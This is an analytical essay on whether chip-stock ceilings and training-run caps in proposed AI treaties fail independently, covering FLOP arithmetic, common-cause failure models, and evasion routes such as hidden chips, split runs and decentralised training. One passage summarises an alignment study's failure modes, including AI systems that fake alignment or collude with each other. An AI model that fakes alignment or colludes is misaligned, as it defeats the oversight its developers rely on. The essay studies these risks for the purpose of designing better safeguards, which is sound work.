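# Chip-stock ceilings and training-run caps: do the two limits fail independently?

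## Background: limits on chips held and limits on training runs

Several groups have drafted international agreements to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems, mainly by controlling computing hardware. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, the chips that can do it are scarce and expensive, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can predict what software will be able to do. A few of the drafts limit both the chips that anyone may hold or connect together and the computation that a developer may use to train any one model. Verifying each limit costs money and uses up goodwill, so having both is worthwhile mainly if one still holds after the other has failed.

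People use the word "compute" both for hardware and for the amount of computation that a model consumes, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A limit on chips applies to the hardware, while a limit on training runs applies to the amount of computation, so the two limits are measured in different units.

### Training runs and the chips behind them

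A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly feed the network examples, measure how far its outputs are from the target, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a vast, general body of data, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

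Epoch AI, in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024. Developers achieved this by training for longer and using more and faster chips. Compounded over fourteen years, that growth comes to a factor of about 1.5 billion, the figure Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues give in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

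The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that the field uses as a standard unit of computing power, can sustain roughly 10^15 operations per second in training under good conditions. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to complete 10^24 FLOP, and models near the frontier in 2025 had already used more than that. Developers want a result in months, so they divide the work among thousands of chips. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis on a web forum, estimates that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Together these could perform 7.2 × 10^18 operations per second, about as many as 7,300 H100s.

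The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so large-scale training with the usual methods needs very fast links between them. This is why several drafts address which chips sit together or share a network, as well as how many exist.

Few firms can make such chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits. A treaty body could in principle watch all of these companies. Software has no such bottleneck, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

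### What each limit forbids

A stock ceiling forbids holding more than a set amount of AI chip capacity. It may apply to a country, a company or a site. Because chips differ in speed, drafters tend to state the ceiling in H100-equivalents or in operations per second (FLOP/s). Holding chips above the ceiling is a violation even if they are switched off.

A cluster limit applies the same rule only to chips that someone has gathered in one place or connected together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a full treaty text and gives the most exact definition. ("Superintelligence" means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) The treaty text defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips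 with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips share a location, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Few connections outside data centres reach that bandwidth, so ordinary users stay below the bandwidth threshold.

A production cap limits how many new chips manufacturers may make in a given period. It doesn't limit existing chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips will matter even if new production soon dwarfs them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total. That seems right, since ten thousand hidden chips can do as much training in a world of a hundred million chips as in a world of twenty million.

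A run cap forbids using more than a set total of FLOP on one training run, but it does not limit how many chips a company can own. A company could own a million H100s and comply, so long as it used them to serve existing models to customers or to train many small ones. Counting chips can verify a ceiling but not a run cap, because for a run cap the inspector has to learn what the chips are doing or have done.

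Proposals also differ on what counts as one run. Scher and colleagues include any process that optimises a model's parameters, from pre-training through fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses a broader definition in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His total also includes the computation used to prepare the data and, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, the computation used to train the larger model. He excludes trial models that people have examined and discarded. Under the same cap, a model could therefore be legal by one definition and illegal by the other.

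### The arithmetic that joins them

Four quantities fix the size of a run:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It stays well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A stock ceiling or cluster limit restricts the number of chips multiplied by their speed, while a run cap restricts the total computation used in training. Neither restricts how long a run lasts, so a limit on chips implies a limit on the size of a run only if we assume a maximum duration.

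Take 16 H100s, the largest set that MIRI's draft tolerates outside monitored sites. An H100 has a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, which are coarser but good enough for much of training, it manages about twice that, or 1.98 × 10^15. At 50% utilisation the set performs

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

and with about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, that makes 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. The set passes 10^22 FLOP after 7.3 days and 10^24 after two years. The website If Anyone Builds It, which carries an earlier version of MIRI's text, has the same figures in its notes, where the drafters describe the assumptions as realistic but optimistic.

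With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the run would take four years instead of two. Adding chips shortens the time in proportion. At the original settings, a hundred H100s would need about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need about twelve days. GPT-4's 2022 cluster, running at half its rated speed, would have reached that total in a little over three days.

Scher and colleagues measure a training run by its raw number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its official size by switching to 8-bit numbers.

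### The drafts and their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four contain numerical thresholds, and the other four focus on verification methods without specifying numbers.

MIRI's draft agreement is the strictest. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. *AI Training*, the earlier text from If Anyone Builds It, treated thirty days without an official response as approval, unless the agency extended the period. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. Models that predate the agreement could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, since the parameters of many are already public and cannot be recalled. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents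 would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because they would let smaller runs reach the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten list chip production caps among its measures.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that its limits are guesses, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. It sets the ban on training runs low on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have broken it. The 16-chip line is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hardly any private person would cross the line by accident, and two years of continuous training is a long time to go unnoticed. But the paper admits that inspectors probably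 could not monitor clusters of that size reliably. A higher line would be easier to police but would allow faster hidden runs.

MIRI's Article V, which contains the chip rule, sets no ceiling on the chips that a country may keep in declared facilities. Inside those facilities, preventing prohibited runs depends entirely on the run cap and the inspectors. Outside them, it depends almost entirely on the cluster limit, because a prohibited run on 16 chips takes too long to be practical. The two limits therefore mostly cover different chips, with some overlap. The chip rule also doesn't help enforce the lower threshold. Sixteen undeclared H100s pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, as the drafters acknowledge, so the duty to report runs of that size relies on honesty or on someone informing.

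*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten put its prohibitions at 10^27 FLOP for a training run and 10^19 FLOP/s for processing speed, with licences required from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. At 16-bit precision, 10^19 FLOP/s is about 10,000 H100s. GPT-4's cluster would have been under that limit. The limit is also close to the size of the smallest data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite images reliably reveal.

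In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s. The second applies to inference, capping how fast a finished model may compute while it produces outputs. For a rough comparison, it can be treated as a cluster limit of about 100,000 H100s, but a developer who trained on a faster cluster would not break it. Aguirre would restrain the chips themselves through a permission system. Hardware in any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular authorisation from a remote "governor", which could refuse it. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The tenfold gap presumably reflects coarser arithmetic on the B200 as well as raw speed, which suggests that a limit in FLOP/s means little until the drafters name the number format.

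The remaining draft with a threshold, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP but does not limit speed. It relies instead on production caps, export controls and controls built into the hardware.

| Draft | Banned above | Supervised above | Limit on chips or speed | Time to reach the run cap at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
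| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model | 116 days |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | production caps only | no fixed time |

The last column divides each run cap by the corresponding speed limit, which gives the shortest time in which someone who obeys the speed limit could reach the cap. For *A Narrow Path* that is 10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years. For Aguirre's figures it is 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, if his inference limit is treated as a limit on the training cluster. The supervised tiers in the two designs keep the same proportions, which suggests that the numbers were chosen in pairs. These times assume full rated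 speed; at 50% utilisation they double to 6.3 years and 231 days.

A run shorter than the time in the table reaches the speed limit first, and a longer one reaches the run cap first. In *A Narrow Path* that time is 3.2 years. MIRI's drafters call even two years an unprecedented length for a training run, so the speed limit will usually bind first. A hundred days at 10^19 FLOP/s comes to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap. At Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s, a hundred days uses 86% of the cap, so a large run of realistic length could reach both of his limits.

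Because of this slack, the run cap in *A Narrow Path* acts as a backup only after the speed limit has been broken by a wide margin or for a long time. If a developer secretly assembled hardware with five times the permitted speed and trained on it for a hundred days, the run would total 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would seriously breach the speed limit but not the prohibition on large runs, and only the licensing rule above 10^25 FLOP would still apply. Under MIRI's pair of limits, even a hundred hidden chips could reach the banned total within four months.

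*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals with thresholds from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Including the two designs at 10^27 FLOP, the proposed thresholds span a factor of a million. Some existing laws also use training thresholds, but to attach duties to large models rather than ban them.

### The diplomatic position in autumn 2026

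None of these agreements is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for theirs did not yet exist, and proposed building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The two leading AI powers have agreed to much more modest measures. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The reported terms include no limit on chips or on training runs.

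## Defining independence before testing for it

Safety engineers usually stack several safeguards so that people stay safe even if some of them fail, a practice called defence in depth. In a nuclear reactor, the usual example, metal cladding encloses the fuel, a steel pressure vessel encloses the core and a containment building encloses the vessel. Radioactive material has to get through all of these before it can hurt anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009) depicts them as concentric barriers (I&C stands for instrumentation and control). An agreement that limits both chips and training runs applies the same idea with two layers.

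The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known image of defence in depth. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a 2023 review, Reason traced some holes to errors and violations by frontline staff and others to poor management decisions or flawed technology. In a compute agreement, an inspector who overlooks a server room would make the first kind of hole, while drafters who left a type of chip out of the definitions would have made the second kind years earlier.

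The benefit of adding safeguards depends on how often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

### The arithmetic of two safeguards

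For two safeguards, A and B, the exact rule is short:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The joint failure probability is the chance that the chip-stock ceiling and the training-run cap both fail against the same attempt. It always equals the chance that the ceiling fails multiplied by the chance that the cap fails given that the ceiling has failed. People can go wrong by using the cap's overall failure rate as the second factor. That rate is correct only if the two limits are statistically independent, meaning that the ceiling's failure doesn't change the chance that the cap fails.

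Suppose that a chip limit and a run cap each fail against 10% of attempts. (Nobody has measured either rate; 10% is just a round number.) Correlation measures how closely the failures go together, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for safeguards that always fail together. If both have the same failure rate p, and ρ is the correlation, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, this gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037.

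| How the failures are related | Chance that the second limit fails once the first has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 37% | 3.7% |
| Always together | 100% | 10% |

When each limit alone lets 10% of attempts succeed, even a correlation of 0.3 between their failures means the run cap would fail in more than a third of the cases where the chip-stock ceiling has failed. The cap would still be worth having, because it would remove 63% of the remaining risk, compared with 90% if the two limits failed independently.

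Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with separate weaknesses to a more reliable one with shared weaknesses. The formula supports this. A run cap that failed 25% of the time, independently of the chip limit, would give a joint failure rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for a cap that failed only 10% of the time but whose failures had a correlation of 0.3 with the chip limit's.

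The correlation can even be negative if the steps that defeat one limit make the other more likely to hold. For example, someone who scatters chips to stay under a cluster limit will usually train more slowly, which gives inspectors longer to notice the run.

### Putting a number on shared causes

Nuclear engineers needed a way to estimate joint failures from plant records. Their simplest tool, the beta-factor model, splits each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from common causes, meaning a single event or weakness that disables both safeguards. The rest strike each safeguard separately. For a pair,

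P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, common causes contribute 2% to the probability that both safeguards fail and separate failures contribute 0.64%, for a total of 2.6%. Common causes produce a fifth of each safeguard's failures here but three-quarters of the joint failures.

Assuming independence underestimates the risk by a larger factor as the safeguards improve. If each failed only 1% of the time, with β still at 0.2, both would fail about 0.21% of the time. That is 21 times the 0.01% that independence would predict, compared with 2.6 times at a 10% failure rate. If a treaty body keeps improving each limit separately, shared weaknesses will therefore make up more and more of the remaining risk.

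American analysts now mostly use related but more detailed models, chiefly the alpha-factor model, which estimates how often a shared cause disables exactly two, three or more components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for one class of pump failure, in which about 1.1% of failures disabled two pumps at once, rising to 3.5% when the cause was environmental. Analysts can estimate such figures because plants have logged their failures for decades. Nobody has comparable records for compute limits, so the 0.2 above is only an illustration, and any β in a treaty assessment would be largely guesswork.

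Timing also matters. In its 2009 report, the IAEA treats two failures as concurrent if the interval between them is too short for anyone to repair the first. For a compute agreement, the relevant interval is the time a forbidden run takes. If a hundred hidden H100s need four months to reach MIRI's banned total, inspectors who find them in the second month can still stop the run. A thousand would finish in twelve days, which leaves little time for repairs.

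The same report distinguishes evident failures from those that stay hidden until someone needs the safeguard. An incomplete chip register is the hidden kind, because it looks like a complete one until someone finds an unregistered chip.

### Three meanings of "independent"

The formulas define statistical independence by how often B fails when A has failed. Designers often mean functional independence, in which the two safeguards share no parts or inputs. A treaty also needs what might be called adversarial independence, in which defeating one limit brings an opponent no closer to defeating the other, even if the opponent is looking for a weakness that both share.

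Functional independence does not guarantee statistical independence, because some attempts are harder to stop than others. Suppose that 90% of attempts come from small groups, against which each limit fails 5% of the time, and 10% come from powerful states, against which each limit fails 55% of the time. Overall, each limit fails against 10% of attempts, as before. Suppose also that the two limits share nothing, so that they fail independently within each group. The joint failure probability is then

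0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

This is more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying the overall rates. When the first limit has failed, the opponent is more likely than not a powerful one, so the second limit fails in about a third of those cases, compared with a tenth overall. No shared device or record explains the difference.

### Programs that failed together

The best evidence for this effect comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expectation that this method would be very reliable rested on the assumption that people who work separately make mistakes independently.

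Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the classic test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

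Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million, a figure derived from the experiment's test statistic. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Their tables also let readers check individual pairs of programs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on 936, including all of those 323. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common, or perhaps one.

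The students had no contact, but they found the same things difficult. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Different faults could also make programs fail together. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describes apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs that were triggered by the same inputs.

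Redundancy still reduced failures substantially. According to the reply, a single version failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, while groups of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. But if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed only about once per million inputs, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk roughly fortyfold.

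Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, joined several of his former students in blaming the result on casual classroom programming. Knight and Leveson answered that the rival UCLA experiment had never tested for independence. They cited a larger NASA-led project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also rejected independence and whose team included one of the critics. In that project, groups of three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

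Knight and Leveson's finding concerned one small program, and they said that it might not extend to others. An arms-control agreement is very different from a small program, but the mechanism seems likely to carry over. If one team designs the chip register and another designs the monitoring of training runs, both will work from the same treaty text, and both may mishandle the same awkward case, such as a new chip that fits none of the definitions. Separate teams are worth having, but they don't prove that the two limits fail independently.

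The question is topical again because language models can now write extra versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. An inspectorate that used one model to write the software for both limits should not assume that the two programs would fail independently.

### Why accident records say little about an opponent

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random. For the pair of programs above, a random input makes both fail about three times in ten thousand, but someone who knew the 323 inputs that do this could make both fail every time.

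Suppose there are twenty routes to a training run that a treaty forbids. On nineteen of them both limits fail together 1% of the time, and on the last one 60% of the time. Someone who picked a route at random would succeed in about 4% of attempts, while someone who knew the weak route would succeed in 60%. The average over all routes is therefore the right measure for accidents, but the worst route matters most against an informed opponent. Real opponents probably fall somewhere in between, since they may not know which route is weakest or may lack the means to use it.

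Reason's model fits accidents better than attacks. Its holes open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it directs attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That makes sense in a hospital, where hardly anyone is trying to cause harm, but a government that wants to train a forbidden AI model will study the slices and act when the holes line up.

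Nuclear plant records have the same limitation. In the database that Ma and colleagues describe, the human causes of failure are accidental actions, inadequate maintenance, failure to follow procedures and inadequate procedures. None of the categories covers sabotage. Recorded common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, a period one year shorter. The drop is good news about the plants, but it provides very little evidence of how they would withstand an intelligent attacker. Records also include only the failures that someone noticed, and a successful cheat on a compute agreement would take care not to be noticed.

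Even without an opponent, testing cannot establish independence when reliability must be very high. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. A compute agreement could tolerate much higher failure rates than an aircraft, but its inspectors would see few serious attempts to violate it, perhaps none.

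Deliberate testing is more informative. The IAEA uses vulnerability assessments, in which specialists examine how well its equipment resists attempts to alter, remove or replace the data, and it often hires outside laboratories to do them. For compute limits, the testers would have to attack the chip limit and the run cap together. Separate assessments could each give a good result and miss a weakness that matters only because both limits share it.

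### A test from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has a practical rule for deciding when two safeguards are independent. Its inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms to learn what happened while they were away. If nuclear material is difficult to measure again, they want more than one such device. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2002) says that this "dual" system must cover each plausible diversion path, meaning a route by which someone could remove material, with two devices. The devices must be functionally independent and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". Two different types of seal would qualify, as would a seal and a camera.

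The glossary treats a second camera of the same kind as a backup in case the first breaks down, not as an independent safeguard. An interruption to the lighting would blind both cameras but leave a seal intact.

This rule suits a compute agreement because it covers tampering by an opponent as well as breakdowns, and because it needs no probabilities, which nobody could supply. In the newer edition, the IAEA (2022) still applies dual measures to material that is difficult to verify but no longer spells out the condition about common failure modes, so the older wording is more useful here.

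The most valuable part of the IAEA's test may be the requirement to check each path separately. In MIRI's draft, for example, only the run cap and its inspectors guard a path through a declared facility. That path has only one safeguard, so it fails the test whether or not the two limits share weaknesses, and a claim that they are independent is meaningless there.

Read literally, the rule is probably too strict for a treaty, because the same governments would pay for both limits and the same agency might well enforce both. People can also weaken a backup by relying on it, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued about nuclear security. It makes more sense to use the rule to find what the limits share, and then to judge how easily an opponent could exploit those shared features.

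Making safeguards different from each other also has drawbacks. The IAEA warned in 2009 that diverse systems add complexity and can introduce new ways to fail, and that operators may not know what to do when two of them disagree. Inspectors would face the same problem if the chip register looked correct while other evidence pointed to an illegal run.

### A table of failure modes

Dung and Mai offer a more systematic method, which they apply to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and they ask which techniques share which failure modes. In a table, they mark whether each of seven alignment techniques is vulnerable to each of seven failure modes. They reach these judgments by argument, drawing on published research, and run no experiments of their own.

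The failure modes include AI capabilities that grow very fast or in sudden jumps, systems that pretend to be aligned, systems that collude with each other, and training that produces good behaviour only in familiar situations. Three of the techniques are vulnerable to almost the same failure modes. The first trains a model on human ratings of its answers, the second replaces the human ratings with those of another AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The second and third have identical vulnerabilities. The first differs only in that collusion between AI systems can't affect it, because all the feedback comes from people. A developer who used all three would have three safeguards that share nearly all their weaknesses.

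Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The table lists debate as resistant to deceptive systems and representation engineering as vulnerable to them, while the reverse is true for collusion and several other problems. Dung and Mai conclude that combining them would prevent almost all the failure modes, if the two techniques are compatible. But their table still shows one clear gap, because both can fail when good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Six of the seven techniques share that weakness.

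Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it is inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. They write that deception and collusion may be problems for this technique, but their table marks it as free of both. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. A table like this can show where two safeguards share a weakness, but not the probability that both will fail.

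The method is easy to apply to compute limits. The rows become the chip limit and the run cap, and the columns become conditions that might defeat them: false chip records, compromised monitoring devices, corrupt or intimidated staff, and training methods that need less compute. If the same condition might defeat both limits, it is a possible common cause of failure.

Two changes are necessary. Dung and Mai can reasonably count failure modes because usually nobody chooses which ones occur. An opponent of a compute agreement does choose, so one shared weakness that is easy to exploit may matter more than five that are not shared. The entries can also differ between routes, since a false chip record may be essential to one attempt and irrelevant to another, so an assessor has to list the routes before filling in the table.

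## Listing the routes to a forbidden training run

Anyone who wants to exceed a run cap needs chips and a way of arranging the work. The chips may be declared, old and undeclared, new and diverted on the way from the factory, or outside the treaty's definition of an AI chip. The work may be a single run at one site, a single run spread over many sites, or several runs that are separate only on paper. These four sources and three arrangements make twelve combinations, but an assessor can learn most of what matters from six routes, one for each source of chips and one for each of the two less obvious arrangements.

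For each route, the assessor needs to know whether the attempt breaks a given limit and whether inspectors could notice if it did. A run cap forbids nearly every oversized run, wherever it happens, but inspectors can enforce it only where they can find out what the chips are doing. An assessor who looked only at the rules would therefore overrate the cap.

### What inspectors have to achieve

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of violating an agreement must be under control, and they divide the task into three sub-problems. Inspectors must prevent escape, in which a monitored facility carries out a forbidden run. They must prevent uncontrolled acquisition by ensuring that every new chip ends up in a monitored facility. They must also detect hidden capacity, meaning existing chips outside those facilities, and bring it under monitoring or have it dismantled.

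A run cap deals mainly with escape, while limits on chips deal with acquisition and hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could prevent both escape and uncontrolled acquisition today, partly because each has a drastic fallback. If monitoring leaves doubts about a facility, someone can cut its power, and if chip tracking fails, the few factories that matter can stop production. Hidden capacity has no such fallback, since nobody can switch off an undiscovered site. They also expect it to become unmanageable first of the three as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, because smaller sites are harder to find.

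The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared nevertheless focus most on preventing escape. A run cap therefore adds most where the two are already fairly confident, and least where they expect verification to fail.

### Routes that use declared chips

The simplest route is to use declared chips for an undeclared training run. In MIRI's draft, only the run cap blocks this route, so inspectors have to establish what the chips have been used for.

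Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which the operator records what its chips do and verifiers test the record, for example by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

How hard this is depends on the cap and the number of chips. At half its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 needs about 560,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, the limit under MIRI's cap. A site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours in a hundred days, so inspectors must account for all but 2.3% of them to rule out a run above that cap. With 100,000 H100s, the margin shrinks to 0.23%. Under a cap of 10^27 operations, the smaller site would need more than six years to exceed the cap on its own, and rough records would be enough. A stock ceiling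 can therefore make a run cap easier to verify, because it leaves fewer chip-hours to account for.

Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about this kind of checking. Re-running work requires computers that both sides trust, and most of the methods in their survey need years of development, although giving inspectors physical access can often take their place. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence ultimately rests on being able to cut a site's power. Cutting the power would work, but it would also stop all permitted activity there, and a treaty that relied on it often would probably not last.

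A second route on declared chips is to divide one project into several nominally separate runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below the anti-money-laundering reporting threshold. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains the same model in five successive runs of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is four times the cap, but the developer violates the treaty only if the cap applies to all the training behind a model rather than to each run.

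Counting chips does not help on this route, because the developer may own every chip legally. MIRI's lower cap on further training deals with part of the problem. The draft also lets inspectors review the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP and request copies of the model. Inspectors who compare the files would have a fair chance of noticing that one run continues another.

### Routes that use chips outside the inspectors' view

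Old chips are the hardest to account for, since many changed hands before anyone had a reason to track them. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. A government that hid one of these clusters would immediately break the cluster limit. It would also break a national stock ceiling if its declared and hidden chips together exceeded the allowance, and the run cap if it trained a model for long enough. No one outside would know about these violations unless someone found the chips or an insider talked.

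Using Epoch AI's counts, Koopmanschap and Barten find that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That estimate is loose, and researchers may not know where a chip is even when they know who owns it. But a tiny fraction of the untraced chips would be enough to exceed MIRI's cap. A hundred H100s running at half their rated 16-bit speed could do so in just under eight months, or in about four with 8-bit arithmetic.

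Inspectors have more chances to catch the diversion of new chips. They can track each chip from the factory to the facility where it is installed, and if some go missing, they can still search for where they ended up. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking works, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because nobody could replenish a hidden stock afterwards and it would shrink as chips wore out. Tracking and searching can each catch what the other misses, but only if the factory records are honest, because a chip left out of those records won't be on anyone's list of missing chips.

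The last source is hardware outside the legal definition. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis and say that further research is needed on whether such chips could support a violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their definition includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose. If a definition misses a usable chip, that chip doesn't count toward the stock ceiling or the cluster limit, and its owner doesn't have to declare the site. The run cap still applies because it covers operations on any hardware, but no inspector will be at the site to count them.

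### One model trained at many sites

Decentralised training means training one model on clusters that are far apart and exchange little data. In ordinary training, the chips pool their corrections to the model after every batch of examples. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

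The usual remedy is for each site to train its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data before the sites average their changes. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced a version called DiLoCo in 2023 and found that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Developers have since reduced the traffic further by compressing what the sites send.

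*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across several of their own data centres and communities that train together over the internet. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects companies to enlarge single sites first. Data centres of that size are hard to hide even when they are far apart. Community training worries treaty designers more because its sites can be small.

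Community runs have been small so far. At the end of 2025, the largest were about a thousand times smaller than frontier training runs. INTELLECT-1, one of the largest that Epoch AI listed at the time, had 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A few months later, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported what it describes as the largest run of this kind, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each expected to have at least eight B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

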